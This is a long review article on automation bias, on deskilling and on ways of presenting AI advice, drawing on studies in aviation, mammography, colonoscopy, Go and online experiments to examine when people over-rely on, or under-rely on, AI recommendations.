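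People can't tell right advice from wrong without looking at the evidence. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) attributes much over-reliance to how people divide their attention. Those who are handling several tasks at once watch a reliable system less and attend to the work that seems to need them. The review found this in both experts and novices, and practice alone didn't remove it. The habit is understandable, since checking a system that is nearly always right nearly always wastes time, but it means the person is looking elsewhere when the system fails.

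Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in a simulated flight task (*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, 1999), which Skitka describes in detail in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and four gauges for events that required them to press a button. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told them the aid could make mistakes but the map and gauges were always right.

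The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.4 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.2. On six other occasions the aid recommended an action that the map or gauges contradicted, and the students took the wrong action 3.9 times on average, even though all the information they needed was on the screen.

The students hadn't overestimated the aid either. It announced events reliably 94% of the time, but they estimated 81%. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more mistakes of both kinds. That is only a correlation, and they may have decided this afterwards to explain their performance.

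Aviation Today (2000) wrote that the gap between performance with and without automated aids should set off "alarm bells". That gap came from the events on which the aid failed, where students with the aid did much worse than those without it. Over all 100 events, students with the aid did better, responding correctly to 89 compared with 84 for those without it.

In an experiment in simulated modern cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that even professional pilots, when describing their decisions afterwards, often "remembered" instrument readings they would have expected to see but that had never appeared. Asking people whether they checked is therefore a poor way to find out whether they did.

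AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a pilot study, led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham, in which ten readers judged mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. On cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked at slightly fewer places per second (0.44 against 0.47) and for slightly less time at each.

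Those changes in gaze of only a few per cent seem small beside a 32-point drop, so perhaps the readers looked at the cancers and dismissed them because the AI had not marked them. The study had only 14 such cancers, and every reader did the unaided round first. False marks didn't mislead the readers in the same way. For healthy women whom the AI had wrongly marked, readers were right more often with the AI (39%) than without it (21%).

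### Experience helps, but not enough

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
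|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The radiologists' experience made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong but almost none when it was right. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious the image was. Even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

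Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers never had the radiologists read without AI. If the 12 mammograms were also harder than the rest, part of the drop would have happened anyway, though a fall from 80% to 20% is probably too large to be explained by that alone. The same table also shows some under-reliance, since the radiologists chose a different answer almost a fifth of the time when the AI was right.

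### Explanations that don't expose a bad model

Showing people how a system reached its answer might help them tell good advice from bad. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested this in a randomised study of 457 hospital clinicians, who diagnosed written cases of acute breathing failure. Some cases came with predictions from a deliberately biased model, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The explanations were heatmaps showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model. When the model was biased, the heatmaps could highlight areas unrelated to the disease.

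The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. A standard model raised that by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. With explanations the drop was 9.1 points, but that difference could easily be due to chance. A heatmap over the wrong part of the chest ought to be a warning, but most of the clinicians apparently didn't treat it as one.

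Other studies also found no clear benefit from adding explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's prediction and to 88.5% when they also saw an explanation, but the further gain was not statistically significant. Berger and colleagues looked at 16 experimental conditions with explanations and found no consistent improvement in people's ability to tell right advice from wrong. Users need to know what a sound explanation would look like to notice an unsound one, and they can't learn that from a heatmap.

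### Confidence and time pressure

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny and treating it as one's own. Shaw and Nave gave people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people want to say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

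In the first of three experiments, 359 participants worked either alone or with an optional chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, with a short justification either way. Participants working alone were right on 46% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot were right on 71% of the puzzles for which it was correct and 32% of those for which it was wrong, although they opened it for only about half of the puzzles.

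When participants consulted the chatbot, they gave its answer 93% of the time if it was correct and 80% if it was wrong. The 80% overstates how much they deferred, because many people would have given the same wrong answer by themselves, and the researchers didn't record first answers that would identify them. The fall from 46% to 32% is better evidence, because participants were randomly assigned to work with or without the chatbot.

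Access to the chatbot also raised participants' confidence from 65 to 77 on a 100-point scale, although about half of its answers were wrong. Their confidence didn't reliably fall as they saw more wrong answers. People who feel sure have little reason to check, so advice that makes them more confident can also make them less likely to notice when it is wrong. Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes.

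The second experiment gives only limited support to the common explanation that time pressure causes over-reliance. A limit of 30 seconds per puzzle cut unaided accuracy from 47% to 33%, but people didn't consult the chatbot more (50% of puzzles, against 54% without the limit). The researchers also found no reliable change in how well people distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. Because people solved fewer puzzles by themselves under the limit, they depended more on the advice being right. A controller or a surgeon with a queue of alerts may behave differently from someone with a single puzzle and a timer.

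Shaw and Nave's experiments with seven brain-teasers show that people will copy a fluent wrong answer to a question that many of them could have solved. The experiments can't establish the pair's broader view, reported by Wharton Executive Education (2026), that AI is a third system of thought, as influential in today's decisions as intuition and deliberation.

### Why people reject right advice

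Rejecting right advice gets less attention than accepting wrong advice, perhaps because ignoring a machine looks like independent judgement. Starke and Baber (2020), in *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality*, had 36 people look for financial fraud, first alone and then with a system that highlighted the important information. Some learned that the system was 100% reliable, others that it was 90% or 80% reliable, and the rest received no figure. Only the people who believed it was perfect consistently followed it. Their median score rose to 100%, and they took half as long. In every other group, people did worse than the system would have done alone.

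The groups were small, but the mistake is natural. People who hear that a system is wrong one time in ten reasonably want to catch that one error. But if the system is more accurate than they are, most of their disagreements with it come from their own mistakes, and they can't tell from its error rate which of its answers are wrong.

Berger and colleagues cite research by Rieger and others for the view that advice disappoints mainly because people can't tell its right recommendations from its wrong ones. A user who can't tell them apart gets the best results from a very good system by never overruling it, but few people given the final decision are willing to do that, and it would leave them with nothing to contribute. This probably explains why people so often get less from highly reliable aids than they could.

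People may also ignore a system's advice because they are confident they can decide without it or believe the system is inferior, according to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even if they had seen it outperform a human forecaster.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) studied how radiologists weigh an AI's prediction. The radiologists estimated the probability of disease from chest X-rays, given the AI's prediction, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history improved their diagnoses, but the AI's predictions didn't consistently do so, even though they contained useful information.

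The researchers compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner who combines evidence by the rules of probability. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own view. They also treated the prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had examined.

Suppose disease and health are equally likely beforehand. The radiologist's reading alone makes disease 4 times as likely as health, while the AI's separate evidence alone makes health 9 times as likely as disease. Together, the evidence favours health by 9 to 4. A radiologist who gives the AI half its proper weight on a log-odds scale treats its 9 to 1 as 3 to 1, and concludes that disease is more likely, by 4 to 3.

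Now suppose the radiologist and the AI agree, and each puts the odds of disease at 4 to 1, or 80%. If their evidence were separate, the odds would multiply to 16 to 1, or 94%. But if the AI has detected only the shadow the radiologist saw, its agreement adds no evidence and the probability is still 80%. Radiologists can therefore give the AI too much weight when it agrees with them, as well as too little when it contradicts them.

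### How knowledge of AI changes reliance

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested whether people who know more about AI rely on it more sensibly. In the study, 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft with advice from either an AI or a human analyst. Misidentification can be fatal in practice, as when American Patriot missile crews shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

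People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to avoid its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

The participants were members of the public, and the researchers couldn't assign them a level of knowledge, so something else about the people who knew more may explain the difference. But the result is a reason to be wary of a short introductory course for military staff, because it could make people who are too sceptical too trusting.

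### Accountability can push either way

In a Radiological Society of North America article, Dratsch suggests that making users feel accountable for their decisions can reduce automation bias. Experiments partly support this. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer mistakes with an automated aid when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. But when Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on professional pilots, it had no significant effect.

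Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, regardless of what the researchers had told them. They may already have been more careful people. It's also possible that professional pilots already feel accountable and that an experimenter can add little to that feeling.

In signal detection terms, accountability can improve discrimination by making people gather more evidence. It can also change the personal consequences of each mistake, which only shifts their threshold for accepting advice, in a direction that depends on whom the organisation blames. A doctor who dismisses an alert that later proves correct leaves a record of having ignored it, while a doctor who follows a wrong alert can blame the system, so doctors have a reason to accept doubtful advice. If the hospital instead treats every signed report as the doctor's own work and accepts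 no excuse about software, they have a reason to reject it.

Sometimes the procedure makes advice harder to reject than to accept. When the model's score was high enough, hotline workers in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's approval to decline an investigation, but not to open one. Such a rule can be sensible if missing abuse is worse than investigating needlessly, but it doesn't help workers see which high scores are wrong.

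### Why telling people to be careful does little

Under the European Union's AI Act, people who oversee high-risk systems are expected to stay aware of their tendency towards automation bias, as Langer, Lazar and Baum explain. Skitka tested this kind of remedy in a second flight experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some were told that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and others that they must. A third group learned about the two typical errors and how to avoid them. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

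The order to verify, the prompt on the screen and a second crew member each had no detectable effect. Students who learned about the errors averaged 2.6 wrong actions out of a possible 6, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed as many unannounced events as everyone else. The group ordered to verify averaged 3.3 wrong actions, so the experiment could have failed to detect a modest benefit, but a rule that people "must" check ought to have a larger effect.

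The difference between the two errors makes sense because an instruction on the screen gives people something to check, and training can remind them to check it. When the aid shows nothing, nothing prompts them to check, so they would have to watch everything all the time, which is the work the aid was supposed to save them.

A general warning also doesn't identify which recommendations are wrong. If it makes people more suspicious of all advice, they move up the table of four users, from accepting too much wrong advice to rejecting too much right advice.

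Shaw and Nave's third experiment improved participants' discrimination between right and wrong advice. They paid half of the 450 participants for each correct answer and told them after every puzzle whether they had been right. These participants followed the chatbot's wrong answers 58% of the time, compared with 80% for the others, and its correct answers slightly more often (92% compared with 88%). Those rates imply that discrimination rose from about 0.3 to 1.2, while the leaning towards advice hardly changed. Some of the improvement may come from participants working harder on the puzzles themselves, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

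Most safety-critical work can't supply feedback like that, because the outcome becomes known much later or, as with detained defendants, never.

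## Does working with AI make people better or worse at the task itself?

After months of using an AI system, a person may make better decisions with it but worse ones alone. Suppose a doctor gets 80 out of 100 cases right on her own and 88 with a new system. A year later, she gets 90 right with the system but only 74 on her own. A hospital that records only assisted decisions would see an improvement. The decline in her own accuracy would appear when the system was down, or when it made a mistake that she would once have caught.

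Researchers call the loss of unaided skill deskilling. To detect it, they have to measure unaided performance before people start using a system and again afterwards. A study of assisted decisions can't reveal it, however large the study is. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, where endoscopists of every skill level found more precancerous growths with AI. This is good evidence about aided performance, but it doesn't show what the same endoscopists would find without it.

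### Why automation can leave people unprepared

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about industrial plants, makes the classic argument that automation erodes the skills it depends on. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires skills that the operator no longer practises. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may control the plant like a novice. Operators also take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

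Knowledge fades too, because people can quickly recall only what they use often. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that understanding of the process.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because operators rarely have to step in. She suggested letting them run the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impossible. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she thought training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

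Her argument is based on earlier research into industrial operators. Decision support differs from plant control in that an endoscopist using an AI system still performs the examination and watches the screen. Only measurement can show whether that is enough practice to keep the skill.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist looks for and removes adenomas, which are growths in the bowel that can become cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one. Endoscopists with higher rates prevent more cancers.

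Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The AI switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

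The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

After AI was introduced, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on days with AI, about 3 points more than on days without it. Both rates were below the original 28.4%, so comparing only those two would show a gain from AI and miss the overall decline. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit in earlier randomised trials may come from a similar decline in the comparison group. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this is hard to support without knowing whether the endoscopists in each trial had already been using AI.

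The drop may also have had nothing to do with AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of eligible examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for, especially as the reason for the examination was unknown in more than a third of cases. Zhou adds that the paper leaves unclear whether the later patients examined without AI were chosen at random.

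Rates fell most at the centres where they had initially been highest, including one where the rate fell from 39.7% to about 28%. Part of this decline could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good few months are followed by more typical ones. Centres that never adopted AI would have shown whether rates were falling anyway, but the study had none.

Even if AI caused the drop, the endoscopists may not have lost any ability. They may have looked less carefully on days without AI, and the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons unrelated to AI. But by the same reasoning, the doctors were unlikely to forget how to recognise an adenoma. A change in attention or effort seems more plausible, and would probably be easier to reverse.

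The effect on patients is also uncertain. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination was almost the same before and after (0.062 and 0.063), but they were too rare for the study to rule out a meaningful change.

### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The outcome measured was the share of examinations in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the Norwegian percentages below aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

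| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced group while they had it. Once it was gone, neither group was detectably better or worse than at the start. The less experienced group's last figure was higher than its first, but they were seeing older patients with more symptoms by then, and adjusting for this removed nearly all of the increase. The experienced group's results are compatible with a change between a drop of roughly 5 points and a rise of about 2, so a loss as large as the Polish estimate is unlikely in this group, but a smaller one is possible.

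Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days when their unaided work was measured, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Perhaps the decline is real but fades after endoscopists stop using AI. The studies' different measures could also explain their different results, since an endoscopist who began to miss only tiny growths would look worse in the Polish data and unchanged in the Norwegian data.

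The first explanation is less convincing in light of a Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), which followed one centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Its endoscopists also alternated between working with and without AI, but their unaided detection did not decline. Those who had started with high detection rates even improved, whereas in Poland the centres with the highest rates had the largest declines.

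Three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, and the patients in rooms with AI may have differed from those in rooms without it. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese researchers acknowledge that endoscopists found more invasive cancers in the rooms without AI (31) than in those with it (16), and attribute this to patient differences that their matching had missed. They suggest that endoscopists may have carried over skills from their work with AI, but accept that the existing studies of deskilling don't settle the matter.

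Direct evidence from other specialties is even scarcer. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling in clinicians only in the Polish study, and *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound operators, found none in that profession.

### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

The Polish endoscopists had decades of experience before they used an AI system, but someone who trains with AI from the beginning may never learn to work without it. Bainbridge worried about this in 1983, when former manual operators were supervising the new automated plants. The plants relied on these operators' manual skills, which the next generation would have no chance to develop.

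A before-and-after study can't detect this problem, because a trainee has no earlier skill to lose. Researchers have to compare people who learned with AI to people who learned without it, testing both groups unaided. Aided performance is especially misleading for trainees, since they often gain the most from assistance. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore, senior trainees using AI were almost as good as consultants at telling cancers from healthy scans. A hospital could easily mistake this result for evidence that the trainees were nearly ready to work alone.

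*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three Polish endoscopists who had trained with AI that marked suspected growths to three who had trained without it. It covered the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each performed without AI after training. This is the right comparison, though on a small scale.

The endoscopists who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found more sessile lesions (12.5% against 7.1%), which are flat and easy to miss. They were no longer using the AI, so these results count against the fear that trainees will become dependent on it. The researchers suggest that the trainees had learned from frequent alerts to inspect the bowel more thoroughly. The trainees did spend about a minute longer on each inspection, though inspection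 times were missing for 38% of patients.

Although the study included 6,000 patients, it compared only six doctors, who were not randomly assigned to a type of training. The three who trained with AI may simply have been more careful people. Even if all three had outperformed all three who trained without it, that ordering would occur by chance one time in 20. The study shows that training with AI needn't prevent people from becoming competent, but it is weak evidence that such training makes them better.

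### Go players after superhuman programs

The best evidence that people can learn from AI comes from Go. Programs overtook the strongest human players in 2016 and 2017, and professionals began to study with them. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin and colleagues used a Go program to score more than 5.8 million moves that professionals had made between 1950 and 2021. The players' decisions improved after the superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had recorded before, and these new moves were more likely to be good than new moves had been in the past.

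Professional Go players compete without a program's help, so their match play measures their own skill. But the evidence is a before-and-after comparison of a whole profession, and some of the improvement may consist of memorised sequences. The result also may not carry over to hospitals, because a radiologist may never learn what happened to a patient, whereas a Go player can replay a lost game at leisure and have a program assess every move.

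### Does feedback improve the person or only the team?

Most laboratory experiments don't tell participants whether their decisions were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and found that only 10 had given participants this feedback. They then compared how many standard deviations better or worse teams performed than the better of the person and the AI alone. The brackets show 95% intervals.

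| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All results | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Results where the AI explained its advice | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

Teams that received feedback tended to do better, especially when the AI also explained its advice. Berger and colleagues propose that explanations help mainly when people can find out whether the AI was right, and so learn how much to trust it. That would fit the clinicians who followed a biased model even after seeing its heatmaps, since nobody showed them which of its diagnoses were wrong.

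The evidence is thin, though. The results with both feedback and explanations come from only four papers. No experiment in the collection randomly assigned which participants got feedback, so the experiments with feedback may have differed from those without it in other ways.

The reanalysis also measures only aided performance, so participants may have learned the task or just learned when to copy the AI. In three datasets that recorded each decision in order, Berger and colleagues found that people came to follow a more accurate AI more closely when they had useful signals to learn from. This improves the team, but someone who has learned only to trust the AI will be no better at the task when the AI fails.

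### What seems to decide the direction

A Go player who studies with a program can choose a move before seeing the program's, learn which was better, and then play the next match alone. Any of these steps could explain why players improved, but researchers have tested some more than others.

Attempting a case before seeing the AI's advice makes people practise judgement they could otherwise skip. None of these studies randomly assigned people to answer first and later tested them without AI, so the effect of answering first on retained skill is unproven. Answering first may not always be necessary either, since Orzeszko's trainees saw the AI's marks while they were still looking and later did well without them.

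Some experimental evidence suggests that feedback on the true outcome helps people use advice well, which is different from getting better at the task itself. Feedback and payment together helped Shaw and Nave's participants resist a chatbot's mistakes, but the participants still had the chatbot available.

Bainbridge proposed regular unaided practice as the remedy, and aviation has made a version of it compulsory. A 2013 US Federal Aviation Administration rule requires airline pilots to practise certain manoeuvres by hand in a simulator, including departures and arrivals on instruments. That year the agency also encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights when conditions were suitable.

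The colonoscopy studies give only mixed support for practice without AI as a remedy. After AI arrived, the Polish endoscopists still did 47% of the examinations in the study without it. If AI caused their decline, that much unaided work wasn't enough to prevent it. The Japanese endoscopists also kept working without AI and did not decline, but neither study varied the amount of practice. A simulator session also differs from a day's work without AI, because an instructor can present a rare failure and tell the pilot afterwards what went wrong. An endoscopist who misses an adenoma on a day without AI usually gets no such correction.

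## Which ways of giving advice lead to better decisions?

Practice and feedback change people slowly, but developers can change an AI system's advice much faster. They can add reasons or a confidence score, withhold the advice until the person has answered, or stop recommending decisions. They can also choose which cases a person sees. Any of these changes could help people tell who is wrong when they disagree with the system, or make that judgment less important.

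### Explanations

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations make people better at using an AI's advice, in an experiment with 1,626 online workers. The workers judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law-school admission test. The researchers chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that both had something to contribute.

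On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, which is complementarity, because the team did better than either the people or the AI alone. When the screen also highlighted the words that most influenced the AI, people were right 88% of the time. On every task, adding explanations to the AI's answer and confidence did not reliably improve accuracy, even when a person had written the explanations.

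The averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Book reviews were a partial exception, since people who saw an explanation did about 5% better when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot those mistakes on their own, so they learned to rely on the AI less.

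For the logic questions, the researchers had written a short supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones. If an AI can offer a good argument whether or not it is right, the argument is poor evidence that it is right. The rules of probability make this exact:

$$\text{odds of being right} = \text{odds before the explanation} \times \frac{P(\text{convincing} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{convincing} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

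Suppose an AI is right 84% of the time, and its explanations are convincing for 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. A convincing explanation should raise the user's estimate that the answer is right from 84% to only 86%, and an unconvincing one should lower it to 72%. Suppose instead that the user can check the explanation against the facts, and 90% of right answers pass but only 5% of wrong ones do. An answer that passes is 99% likely to be right, while one that fails is only 36% likely to be right.

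Explanations written by language models may widen the gap between how convincing an answer sounds and how likely it is to be right. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes a study in which such explanations improved laypeople's diagnoses by about 13% when the AI was right and worsened them by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the advice was bad, presumably because they could compare the explanation with what they already knew. But medical training doesn't always protect against bad advice, since the clinicians who saw a biased model's heatmaps still followed the model.

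### When an explanation can be checked

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help people decide only to the extent that they make the AI's answer easy to verify. Its main example is a maze. If an AI merely states that the maze has a way out, the user must trust it or solve the maze. If the AI draws the route, the user can check whether the line crosses a wall. Most explanations in the research literature describe which facts influenced the AI, but that rarely shows whether its answer is correct.

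Fok and Weld sorted 29 comparisons from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed this kind of check. All five comparisons that allowed it achieved complementarity. Of the other 24, only three achieved it, and in those three people did just as well when they saw the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation. The split is clean, but they classified the explanations themselves, after the studies' results were public. The five successes also come from tasks such as trivia questions and mazes, so the pattern is a good reason to test checkable explanations in hospitals but doesn't show that they work there.

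Checking has to be much quicker than deciding from scratch. Suppose a check takes $k$ minutes, solving a case takes $s$ minutes, and the AI is right in a share $q$ of cases. Someone who checks every answer and solves only the cases that fail spends $k + (1-q)s$ minutes on average, which is less than $s$ when

$$k < qs$$

With a 90% accurate AI, a two-minute check and a ten-minute case, the average falls from ten minutes to three. (This assumes that the check never gives a false result.)

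Some safety-critical advice is easy to check. If a system warns that a patient is allergic to penicillin and shows the relevant line of the medical record, a doctor can confirm it in seconds. But when a judge has to decide, nobody can yet check a prediction that the defendant will be rearrested.

Even on a suitable task, often only one of the two possible answers is easy to check. A drawn route can prove that a maze has a way out, but a failed route doesn't prove that there is none. Similarly, an AI that marks a tumour shows the radiologist where to look, but if it finds nothing wrong, the radiologist would have to read the whole scan to confirm that. Explanations therefore help least with missed problems, which Skitka's training for students also failed to reduce.

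### Confidence displays

A confidence score is supposed to show users which answers are most likely to be wrong. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, the AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews. Displaying "84% sure" beside every answer would have been calibrated, but it would not have helped users find the eight mistakes.

The AI's actual confidence scores did help distinguish its correct answers from its mistakes. It made one mistake among the 25 reviews where it was most confident and seven among the other 25. Labelling the two halves "96% sure" and "72% sure" would also have been calibrated, and the user could have seen which answers were more likely to be wrong. On Li and Steyvers's measure of discrimination, where a coin toss scores 0.5, this split scores 0.72.

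Good confidence scores are only useful if people act on them. When the researchers asked participants how they had used the AI, only 22% of the 409 answers analysed mentioned its confidence, and 6% described a cut-off, such as accepting anything above 85%. Every group that received advice also saw the confidence scores, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the scores and how much from the recommendations.

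The researchers also used the AI's confidence to decide how much to explain. When the AI was confident, the screen showed the case for its answer, and when it was unsure, the screen also showed the case for the alternative. People agreed with the unsure answers less often, as intended, but their overall accuracy didn't improve. A person who doubts a recommendation must still find the right answer.

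Other evidence for confidence displays is no stronger. In the face-matching study by Kokje and colleagues, showing the similarity percentage helped only when the program was right. In an experiment on meal choices, discussed below, a warning that the AI was unsure made no detectable difference compared with an explanation alone.

A confidence display is very easy to add, but it typically fails when the AI gives a wrong answer with high confidence. A sensible user of the scores would be least likely to catch the single error among the AI's 25 most confident answers. If a model fails in a new way, for example because a hospital has changed its scanner, all of its mistakes may come with high confidence scores.

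### Answering before seeing the advice

People can ignore both explanations and confidence scores. Cognitive forcing is meant to prevent this with rules that make people think before they use the advice. The idea came from medicine, where checklists and compulsory pauses serve the same purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied it to AI advice in an experiment with 199 online workers, who looked at photographs of meals and chose a substitute for the ingredient highest in carbohydrates.

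Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to wait 30 seconds, press a button, or choose an answer before seeing them. The simulated AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals. The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
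| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled accuracy on the meals where the AI was wrong, but people without any AI still did far better on them. Overall accuracy did not change, so people must have done slightly worse with forcing when the AI was right, at roughly 67% compared with 72%. Forcing therefore reduced over-reliance and somewhat increased under-reliance, but the trade-off was favourable.

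The 8% is remarkable because the mistakes were easy to check. The AI failed to recognise the starchiest food on the plate, and the screen listed the ingredients it had recognised, so anyone who compared the list with the photograph could have seen what was missing. Explanations like this evidently help only when users check them.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and those who liked or trusted their system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A hospital that chose a design by staff preference could easily pick the less safe one. Forcing also seemed to help some people more than others. Among participants who enjoy demanding mental work, it raised the share of completely correct choices when the AI was wrong from 2% to 11%. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

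A trial in *npj Digital Medicine* gives a more discouraging result for clinicians. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Half saw the AI's answer before listening. The other half listened and answered, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

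The researchers told participants that the AI was 96% accurate, then made it fail more and more often. It was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. The accuracy of participants' final answers fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. On the last ten, participants who had answered before seeing the AI's answer were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

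The trial doesn't support answering first, but it doesn't show that answering first is harmful. The 13-point difference in the last block could be chance, since its 95% interval, estimated from the published averages and spreads, runs from about −2 to 27 points. Everett and colleagues similarly found a 3-point difference in favour of seeing the AI's opinion first among physicians diagnosing written cases, but that could also be chance (P = 0.22).

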